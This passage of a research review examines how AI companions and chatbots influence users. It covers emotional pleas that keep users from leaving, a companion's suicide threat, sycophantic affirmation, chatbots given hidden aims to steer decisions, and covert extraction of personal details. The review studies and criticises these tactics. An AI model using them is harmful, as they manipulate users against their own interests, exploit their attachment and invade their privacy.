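After the conversation, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of each reply's effect came through each feeling. A feeling can account for part of the effect only if the reply changes it and it is associated with staying longer or writing more.

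Curiosity accounted for part of the teaser's effect on time, messages and words. Anger accounted for part of every tactic's effect on messages and words, but not on time, which suggests that irritated people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for any of the effect. The plea seemed to make people less curious about what Jessie would say next.

These results are less certain than the effect of the replies, because the researchers could not randomly assign feelings and participants rated their feelings only afterward. Someone who had just spent five more minutes asking questions might conclude that they had been curious.

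The researchers also read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. So what the paper counts as engagement includes many participants' repeated attempts to leave.

Overall, 42.8% of these participants replied politely, including more than half of those who received the needy plea or "You're leaving already?" One person responded to repeated pleas by telling Jessie to take care of herself too. Another, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". But about a third of those who replied to the arm-grabbing reacted negatively, with messages such as "weirdo...".

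Politeness may explain more of the effect than the mediation analysis shows, because the questionnaire didn't measure it. People can feel obliged to answer without feeling guilty. After the failed replications of the 1990s politeness experiment, these replies are useful evidence that people are still somewhat polite to software. But participants may have expected researchers to read their replies, so it is hard to say how much of the politeness was meant for Jessie.

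A second experiment, with 1,160 people matched to the US population, tested whether the teaser works better after a longer conversation. Participants talked to the companion for five or fifteen minutes, then received the teaser or the friendly goodbye. The teaser again had a large effect, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. After fifteen minutes, the teaser left people more curious than the friendly goodbye did (68 against 52 out of 100), but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more (57 against 58). This resembles the gap between wanting and liking, though over a couple of minutes instead of a month.

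De Freitas and colleagues conclude that this kind of influence doesn't require a deep bond. This holds for the teaser, the only appeal they tested in this way and the one least likely to depend on a bond. They accept that appeals to guilt might become stronger in longer or more intimate relationships. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to become attached to Jessie, so the absence of guilt in these experiments is little evidence that a man who has talked to the same companion for two years wouldn't feel it.

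### The cost to companies

Keeping a user in a conversation for another minute hurts the company if it makes the user cancel. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a user of an imaginary app says goodbye and the companion gives one of six replies. They rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 60 for pressure to respond, 70 for the needy plea and 74 for the grabbed arm. The averages for the teaser (43) and "You're leaving already?" (48) did not differ detectably from the average for the neutral reply. People's willingness to criticise the app to others followed the same pattern. The plea and the grabbed arm also made people more likely to think the company deserved to be sued, although the averages were only 31 and 37, compared with 17 for the neutral reply.

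The most effective appeal in the earlier experiments therefore did no visible harm to the company. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that users don't see such tactics as harmful, which makes them especially tempting. But participants did rate the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they seem to have noticed the tactic without minding it enough to leave.

The rather curt neutral reply may have hidden a small negative effect of the teaser. It read "Okay. That's all for now", and an average of 46 suggests that people did not like it much. The teaser might have looked worse next to a warmer goodbye. Participants were also imagining how they would feel about an app they had never used, and people often don't do what they say they intend to do.

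If the ratings do predict behaviour, the needy plea is a poor choice for a company. It kept users for another 26 seconds in the earlier experiment and raised the intention to quit by 24 points in this one. Yet about one in five of the manipulative replies in the audit were needy pleas. Companies may not have noticed that their characters were making them, or people who are fond of a companion may react to its pleas differently from strangers.

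### People in relationships with a companion

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a University of Washington study, reports on interviews with 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also went back through their old conversations and shared excerpts. Participants had used a range of companion apps and general-purpose assistants.

One woman decided to delete her companion app after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged back in for the study several years later, the companion told her it had missed her.

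Another woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Someone else had based the character on a figure from a novel who had a mental illness, which may explain the threat. But she had not read the book, and the companion had behaved like a gentleman at first, so she did not knowingly agree to take part in that story.

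Companions also made emotional appeals when users weren't trying to leave. A student who told his companion he was tired of studying got a reply asking whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what had made it worry. A woman said her companion kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she swore she did. She suspected the platform sent its unprompted messages partly to get her to chat, but she also thought the companion might need company more than she did.

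Another participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. This quickly used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay for more. Her account connects an emotional appeal to a company's income more directly than any of the experiments do. It cannot show that the company designed the app to start quarrels so that it could sell messages, because a character with a bad temper would have the same effect on her bill.

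The study calls such behaviour a "relationship-based deceptive pattern", meaning a design that exploits people's impulse to build and look after relationships so that they act in the product's interests instead of their own. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, describe seven types:

- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
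- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- soliciting care
- validating them excessively
- gaslighting, or making them doubt their own thoughts

For each type, they identify the social tendency it exploits and how a company could profit from it. Manufactured intimacy, for example, exploits the wish to feel understood, and what users then reveal could help target advertising. Some of these links to profit come from users' experience, such as the paywall after an argument, but others are only possibilities.

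The examples come from the romance study, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own conversations with Character.AI characters. In one, a user worries about getting into trouble for missing a nine o'clock curfew, and a romantic companion replies, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." This reply clearly goes against the user's interests, whatever the company's motives.

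A general-purpose assistant that explains how to cook potatoes and then offers more recipes is harder to judge. Hiniker and colleagues count this as endless coaxing, but a cook may welcome the offer. By their definition, the offer is a deceptive pattern only if it serves the product at the user's expense, and readers often can't tell from a chat log whether it does. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* claims that companions are designed to hold on to their users, but this is also hard to establish from its interviews, which show how the companions behaved and not whether anyone designed them to behave that way.

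### People who struggle to leave

A study led by Carnegie Mellon University looked at people who had trouble giving up an AI companion. The researchers analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 of these people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered*. They use "addictive intimacy" to describe how the qualities that make these relationships rewarding can also make them hard to leave. If they are right, removing manipulative farewells would solve only part of the problem, because a companion can be hard to give up even if it always says goodbye politely.

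The article also describes a married Danish man in his fifties, whom it calls Martin. When he tried to end a relationship with an AI character named Quinn, the character responded with pleas such as "Keep me anyway". Martin knew that the messages were generated, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. Afterwards he shook, cried and slept badly. He reacted very differently from most people who had known Jessie for fifteen minutes, which supports the suggestion that pleas become more powerful as attachment grows. But this is one man's account in a news story, and a breakup can be painful without any pleading.

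Small studies like these can show that a behaviour occurs and describe it in detail. The University of Washington participants used many different systems, so follow-up questions and claims of need are evidently not limited to one app. Excerpts from their conversations support some of what they remembered. The interviews also revealed behaviour, such as jealousy of a human boyfriend, that the audit could not have found with its four pairs of messages.

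The study cannot show how common these appeals are. One of the 16 participants (about 6%) reported a suicide threat. Even if the researchers had picked participants at random from everyone in a relationship with an AI, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%. The sample was not random, and some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships. The study also favoured memorable moments over ordinary goodbyes. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to describe the same diary exercise, reports that the researchers asked participants about "milestone conversations" and paid them according to how many entries they completed.

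Another problem with interviewing only people who struggled to leave is that there is nobody to compare them with. Even if most of them say their companion begged them to stay, we can't tell whether the begging held them back, because companions may beg just as often when people leave without difficulty.

A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of selection bias. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a study of more than 300 Reddit posts about dependence on Character.AI, by users who gave their ages as 13 to 17. Some reported lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships. Because the researchers selected posts about dependence, the study can't show how common it is. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Only 9.5% mentioned emotional dependence or addiction,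 and 71% mentioned no harm. This isn't a reliable rate either, since people who join such a community are probably happier with their companions than those who have quit.

Researchers rely on such samples partly because conversations with chatbots are usually private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon also study court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulate conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court documents describe the most serious cases, and simulated users can't experience harms such as lost sleep. Companies could get much better evidence by turning off emotional appeals for a randomly chosen half of their users, then comparing how long the two groups stay and how they feel about it a month later.

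## Steering what users believe, decide and disclose

An AI system can keep people in a conversation and also influence what they do afterwards, such as which phone they buy, whether they apologise to a friend, or who they tell about their health. The system usually supplies information as well as social cues, and only some experiments separate the effects of the two.

### Decisions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants and asked them to make hypothetical decisions with its help. Some chose what to buy, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist, and the harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

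The neutral assistant tried to help the participant. The second had a hidden aim of steering the participant towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of aim and a set of established psychological tactics, including charm and guilt trips. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option after the conversation.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
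| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract reports purchase figures of 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had only a hidden aim. These differ from the figures in the table, but the effect sizes in the results match the table.

Giving an assistant a hidden aim roughly doubled harmful choices about purchases and tripled them for emotional problems. Adding a list of tactics made no further difference. In emotional scenarios, nearly half of the replies from the third assistant, which had the list, tried to make the participant feel good, and about 5% used guilt. But the second assistant, which had no list, was also told to influence people covertly and was free to use charm. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether charm itself has an effect.

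The tactics may also have made people suspicious. Among people choosing purchases, 29% of those who talked to the third assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the second and none for the neutral one. Most people still called both manipulative assistants helpful.

Nobody in this trial spent any money, and people might be more careful with their own savings. Each combination of assistant and type of decision had only about 40 participants. Even with the neutral assistant, participants moved to a harmful option in more than a quarter of purchase decisions, which suggests that some of them found the scenarios confusing or didn't think hard about them.

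*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that differed only in personality. They all had the same aim, which participants could easily see. A chatbot called Alex asked 360 people in the EU and the UK to give to an invented wildlife charity. Alex was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, giving eight combinations. After talking with Alex for three minutes, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

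Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (*p* = 0.07). The pessimistic versions, which talked about loss and death and never mentioned hope, raised slightly more than the optimistic ones. The difference was borderline significant and explained about 1% of the variation in donations. Pessimism had much clearer effects on how participants felt. It worsened their mood and made them rate Alex as less trustworthy and less competent.

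Participants who trusted Alex more did give more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust and €0.92 for each extra point of competence. A charity might conclude that it could raise more money by making its chatbot seem trustworthy. The results for pessimism count against this. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and competence by 0.37, so if those ratings had driven donations, it should have cost the charity about 55 cents per person:

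0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

Instead, donations rose slightly. Pessimism may have made the animals' situation seem more urgent, which could have outweighed the loss of trust. Or people who already wanted to give may have rated Alex more kindly, in which case trust was not the cause.

The lack of a clear difference in donations is only modest evidence that personality has no effect. The experiment was large enough to detect medium effects reliably but could easily have missed small ones. People also did not perceive some of the personalities as intended. In a separate check with 193 people, only about a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive Alex recognised it as submissive. The emotional versions told stories while the rational ones quoted statistics, so participants did not all get the same information.

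*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) came closer to isolating the cue, because its AI assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. The 407 participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment, both before and after talking to the assistant, which argued against the experts.

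The researchers varied the assistant's manner in two ways. A warm assistant praised the participant's question and added emojis, while a neutral one did neither. Separately, some assistants explained the arguments through the participant's own job, studies or hobbies. No version was more persuasive than the plain assistant, which had neither feature. Warmth or personal explanations alone made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

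In every group, whatever the assistant's manner, most participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The researchers detected no difference between the groups. Some of this change may have nothing to do with AI, since every participant heard only the case against the experts before deciding again, and the assistant encouraged them to reconsider. The study had no comparison group that simply read the objections on paper.

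"Great question" and an emoji also convey little warmth, and they may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flooding. The result provides little evidence about an assistant that someone has confided in for months. Still, on this evidence, a company that added the same touches to make its assistant more convincing would be wasting its effort.

### Sycophancy and people's judgement of themselves

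People also ask chatbots about their own behaviour. If a man describes shouting at his brother and the chatbot replies that he had every right to, he may be less inclined to apologise. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call it social sycophancy when a model affirms a user's actions or self-image, and not just their factual claims.

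They first measured how often 11 widely available models did this. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In all of these posts, readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

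The second percentage counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave about 1,430 of these in response to 6,560 statements, so the share of all replies that explicitly endorsed a harmful act was closer to 10%. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The models tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced.

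The researchers ran three experiments, with a total of 2,405 Americans, to test how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table shows how much sycophancy changed their answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

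| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, supposedly from a human or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. People who have been through a quarrel have already formed a view of it, so a chatbot may be less likely to change their minds. Still, one point on a seven-point scale is a considerable effect for a single conversation.

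Most of these measures cover what people thought and intended. The researchers also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, which are a little closer to behaviour. 75% of people who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

The first experiment varied the tone of the replies separately from whether they supported the user. Some replies were warm, informal and human-like, and others were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, but being told they were right affected both. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply more if they thought a human had written it, but it did not influence their judgement any more than the same reply labelled as coming from an AI.

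These results don't rule out an effect of warmth over a longer period. Participants in the first experiment read only one reply, about someone else's problem, and the live experiment did not vary tone. Warmth and agreement also tend to occur together in real models. For example, Kirk and colleagues' steering vector made a model both warmer and more sycophantic. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier could therefore also make it agree with users more, and that agreement could change their judgement.

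The experiments also had no neutral condition and compared approval only with disapproval. If people rate their confidence that they were right at 5 out of 7 after talking to a sycophantic model and 4 after talking to a critical one, the sycophantic model may have raised their rating, the critical one may have lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. That is a good practical reason for leaving them out, but the experiments therefore don't show how people would have judged themselves if they had asked nobody.

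Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the model for similar questions. Many described the model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective. A chatbot may therefore gain some of its influence from seeming like an impartial machine rather than a friend.

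### Information against rapport

One objection to worrying about social cues is that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information. If so, a cold chatbot with many arguments would change more minds than a charming one with few, and making chatbots less human-like would do little to reduce their influence. The best evidence for this view is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

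In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

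The AI systems changed people's minds more than any of these groups did, beating ordinary people by 8.2 points and canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then tried two ways to close the gap with the debaters. They coached 43 debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their old conversations. Separately, they limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed.

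| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned each nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. They also rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like, even though it was less persuasive.

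Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Most of the human persuaders said they relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts, but their conversations were no more persuasive than those of the people who led with information.

This is strong evidence that the amount of information matters, but it doesn't show that rapport has no effect. The researchers had instructed every AI to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective, and no AI tried to win people over by befriending them. Restricting the messages reduced several things, including how well people felt understood, so the loss of persuasiveness could have more than one cause.

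The debaters' results suggest that persuasiveness depended on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 claims but persuaded people no better. In a statistical model that included the restricted AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI systems that made the same number of claims, although the 95% confidence interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. Rapport could explain this small advantage, but so could a debater's skill in choosing the two or three arguments most likely to work.

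Research on charitable giving offers some further support for the idea that rapport helps persuade people. Genç and colleagues cite an earlier study in which chatbots that people took for human raised more donations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, an AI or a professional canvasser encouraged people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

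The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, but people also found it more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers. Those ratings are hard to interpret because the AI scored higher on every quality the researchers measured. The researchers acknowledge that people who have just been persuaded to give may think well of whoever persuaded them.

The persuaders in these experiments were also all strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A chatbot that has discussed a user's divorce with them for six months is no longer quite a stranger, but none of these experiments tested whether its political opinions would be more persuasive. However, Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which adding sympathetic, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

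Rapport could also increase an AI system's influence by leading people to talk to it more often, even if no single conversation becomes more persuasive. In a hypothetical case where a warmer manner makes each conversation 10% less persuasive but leads people to have 30% more of them, total influence would rise by 17% (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up, which nobody has shown.

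The number of conversations may matter a good deal, because the effect of a single conversation fades. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity conversations.

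Even if information accounts for most of the persuasion, the influence may not be honest. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could barely tell when their conversation partner was making things up. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

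The researchers give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. If the third is right, a long list bypasses people's judgement while appearing to give them reasons. An assistant that answers a doubtful customer with thirty claims in a few seconds leaves the customer little time to check any of them, even if its tone is neutral.

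### Disclosure

A company or a criminal may want to learn something from a user rather than change their mind. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that helped people with an ordinary task while secretly trying to obtain personal details. The study covered 84 participants, three language models and three kinds of task. The most effective version adapted its approach to each person and obtained the kind of information it targeted 73.3% of the time.

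The strategies roughly tripled disclosure of the targeted information (a 205% increase) and raised disclosure of personal information in general by about 61%, compared with chatbots that had the same secret aim but no special strategy. The chatbots without a strategy still obtained some private information in 54.8% of cases. That figure probably covers private information of any kind. It can't be the baseline for the 205% increase, because tripling it would give more than 100%.

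Participants did not notice the manipulation, and rated the chatbots that used the strategies as more empathetic and trustworthy. They often assumed a chatbot asked questions because it needed the answers to give good advice, so they may have revealed more for practical reasons rather than because it seemed to care. For example, someone who wants a restaurant recommendation has a practical reason to mention their budget, and would also type it into a search form.

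The strategies mixed social influence with misdirection and offers of more useful advice, so the results cannot show how much the social part contributed. The disclosure itself might also have raised the empathy rating, since someone who has just talked about their own life for ten minutes may feel that the chatbot took an interest. With so few participants, the figures for any one model or task are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also note that people worried about privacy sometimes give chatbots invented details, so some of the extra answers a chatbot collects may be false.

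A much larger set of experiments suggests that it matters whether an AI seems human. Gausen describes games in which 16,000 people talked to a partner who might be a person or an AI. Participants had an incentive not to share information with an AI, yet AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of them. If players revealed their secrets because they mistook the AI for a person, human-like language was probably essential to its success. Gausen's talk describes the games only briefly and gives no figures for this result, so it is hard to know how far it applies to people who know they are using a chatbot.

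When people do know, warmth seems to have only a small effect. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people with warm models said they were only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, though what they said may not match what they typed to the models.

People may also disclose more to an AI system because it is not a person. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which users disclosed more to AI than to people. Someone ashamed of a gambling debt might tell a chatbot about it because it won't tell their family or think less of them, but they might overlook the company that stores the conversation. In such a case, the risk would come from being less cautious than they would be with a person, rather than from feeling a social bond with the chatbot.

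### What has happened in real products

Sycophancy is the best-documented form of steering in products that people use. The models Cheng and colleagues tested were publicly available, and the sycophantic model in their live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so it is reasonable to expect some of the same effects on ordinary users. OpenAI mistakenly released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it. Emotional appeals to users who try to leave are also well documented in companion apps.

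Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that election campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. These reports are evidence of the practice, but they don't establish that it changes votes. The effects are less clear than in the experiments, where people were paid to stay for a conversation that lasted about 14 minutes, because a voter can immediately delete an unwanted text message.

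In the studies described here, all the evidence for hidden commercial aims and the targeted extraction of personal details comes from experiments. Sabour and colleagues used invented choices, and Zhang and colleagues built their own chatbots. Both kinds of steering would be hard for outsiders to find in a real product, because users mostly failed to notice them and only the company can see everyone's conversations. But building such a chatbot takes no unusual skill. Zhang and colleagues used existing models without retraining them, and Sabour and colleagues found that a hidden aim was enough to steer users, even without expert tactics.

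The most serious allegations concern deaths. Genç and colleagues mention reports linking companion chatbots to the suicide of a 14-year-old and to a plot to assassinate a head of state. Cheng and colleagues cite cases in which people have linked sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide, including a 2025 news report of a lawsuit over ChatGPT and a teenager's death. These reports establish that families and others have blamed chatbots, but not that a chatbot caused or contributed to a particular death. A lawsuit begins with one side's account, and a settlement would not decide whether it is true.

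Transcripts can sometimes show what a chatbot wrote, such as whether it encouraged a plan or told the user to seek help. They are much weaker evidence of what the user would have done without it, since the user may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in crisis. Identifying which feature of the chatbot mattered is harder still. The same transcript could be consistent with a teenager staying in the conversation out of attachment, taking the chatbot's agreement as permission, or acting on information it supplied.

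## What weakens the effect: design, warnings and law

In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the reply "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people in a conversation longer than a friendly goodbye did. A developer could train a chatbot not to write it, an app could warn users that it is a pressure tactic, and a government could forbid it. Researchers have tested some design changes, and at least one kind of warning, on hundreds or thousands of people. Several laws rely on a simpler measure, reminding users that they are talking to software, but the case for these reminders depends more on assumption.

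### Removing the cues

In 1993, as Cheng and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticised language that attributes human qualities to technology, such as a machine saying "I". He called this the "Humpty Dumpty syndrome" and argued that it can mislead and confuse users. A program that greets a student with "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions" could just as well display "This is a multiple choice exercise."

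FlowingData quotes New York Times reporting on Shneiderman's reaction in 2023 when ChatGPT apologised for being unable to help with a request. He wanted the reply to "clarify responsibility", for example by stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. That wording removes the pronoun and also names the company that made the rule, whereas "I won't be able to help" makes the assistant sound reluctant, as if the user could coax it or argue with it.

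The usual defence of chatbots using "I" is convenience. In *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, Cooperman (2026) put the question to ChatGPT, whose reply included the argument that "I misunderstood your question" is shorter and clearer than "The model was unable to understand the question". Cooperman answered that a chatbot can leave the speaker out and write "Could you please rephrase that". She is right that most practical replies need no "I", but her claim that "a single letter of the alphabet" is to blame for suicides and obsessive attachments goes far beyond the evidence. In Cohn and colleagues' experiments, using "I" had no general effect on how human or trustworthy a system seemed. A companion chatbot can also produce pleas for a user to stay without using the pronoun.

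*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects other proposals from earlier research, such as avoiding verbs like "think" and "know", stating who built the system, and denying that it has a body or feelings. Eleven of the papers reviewed proposed changes to a system's output, but only five tested whether the changes made the system seem less human.

They also asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to sound less human. Two people judged each of 700 examples, and at least one of them found something human-like in about 80%. Even a short reply could need several changes. Making "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" less human would mean removing the pronoun, the empathy and the question. Some participants also objected to wording that a designer would want to keep. They thought that "maybe" and numerical statements of confidence made a system sound as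 if it could think. A medical assistant that dropped "maybe" to sound more like a machine would mislead people about how reliable its answer was.

Stopping a chatbot from explicitly claiming to be human may not make it seem much less human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew that it was a chatbot, and its instructions prevented it from claiming to be a person or to have a body or emotions. Almost 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it on the "conscious" side of the scale.

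The second figure may partly reflect the questionnaire, which introduced the idea of consciousness. When the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. People most often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). A developer can delete phrases like "I feel your pain" without making a chatbot less useful, but disrupting the flow of its conversation would make it less useful.

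Among the cues that designers can easily change, writing style seems to matter more than names and pictures. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight chatbot designs on about 1,250 participants. One machine-like version called itself "bot#15789", showed a picture of a computer and wrote in a distant, procedural way. Human-like writing did most to make a chatbot seem human, but the design as a whole explained only 1.6% of the variation in people's ratings. Differences between the participants explained some of the rest.

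### What plainer chatbots cost

Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human, using only 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one. People liked its replies about as much as the original model's, and it scored slightly better overall on a standard set of tests. A comparison model trained on 500 pairs chosen without regard to tone also came to sound less human, as one would expect if people mildly prefer plainer answers.

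These were general-purpose requests, however, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people preferred more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support. Someone asking how to install a server loses nothing by getting a plain answer, but the same tone could hurt someone who writes "my father died this morning". In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest model were the most likely to feel worse for it.

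After talking with GPT-4o, 76% of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first group said they would prefer a more human-like system. This is hard to reconcile with the choices people make between pairs of answers. Perhaps they took "human-like" to mean better conversation, with fewer misunderstandings, rather than more claims to have feelings.

In a second experiment, the same team randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four chatbots with different cues. One had a human name, emoji, informal language and uneven response times. Another was warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. The third had both sets of features, and the fourth had neither.

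People rated the version with both as more human, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. It also led people to write more, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.25. The paper describes this measure in one place as the number of messages and in another as their length. The chatbot also wrote more, so people may have written some of the extra text to match it. Trust did not change. In a game with real rewards, each participant decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the most and least human-like versions received almost exactly the same amount. The experiment was large enough that even a small effect on trust would probably have shown up.

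These results suggest that removing cues would reduce use of a company's product without reducing trust in it. People worried about engagement want that reduction, but it is also a reason a company might not remove the cues voluntarily. If human-like design doesn't raise trust, removing it won't correct misplaced trust. The researchers acknowledge that conversations about food are a weak test of this, since little depends on whether a recipe is right. The paper's three senior collaborators all worked at Google Research, which has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that regulators should avoid blanket restrictions.

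The effects also differed between countries. Human-like design made Brazilian participants more willing to use the AI again and more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human name and informal language, but without the extra warmth, had the opposite effect. Each version was tested on only about 100 people per country, so these results are best treated as leads for further research. Still, a rule about tone that suits one country may not suit another.

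A system can also seem less human by repeatedly saying that it is an AI. But in *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of synthetic conversations with companions, American raters found replies with such statements less likeable and trusted them less as a source of sound judgement. The study lists no matching drop in how human the replies seemed. Claims about a relationship with the user did worse, lowering liking, human-likeness and both kinds of trust that the study measured. If that holds for real users, a company could make its companion more popular by removing such claims. But the raters had no history with the companions, and long-term users may most want to hear claims that sound false to a stranger.

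Xiao and colleagues want designers to match a system's cues to its abilities. They mention that human-like agents have helped in virtual health consultations and psychiatric care. Their proposal protects people from expecting too much of a weak system, but it offers less protection against a capable one, because it would allow a companion that converses very well to sound very human.

### Labels and reminders

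An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that chatbots in emotionally sensitive conversations should frequently remind users that they are talking to an AI system with clear limits, instead of giving a single notice at the start. Lawmakers find reminders attractive because they are cheap and do not require anyone to decide which chatbot replies are acceptable.

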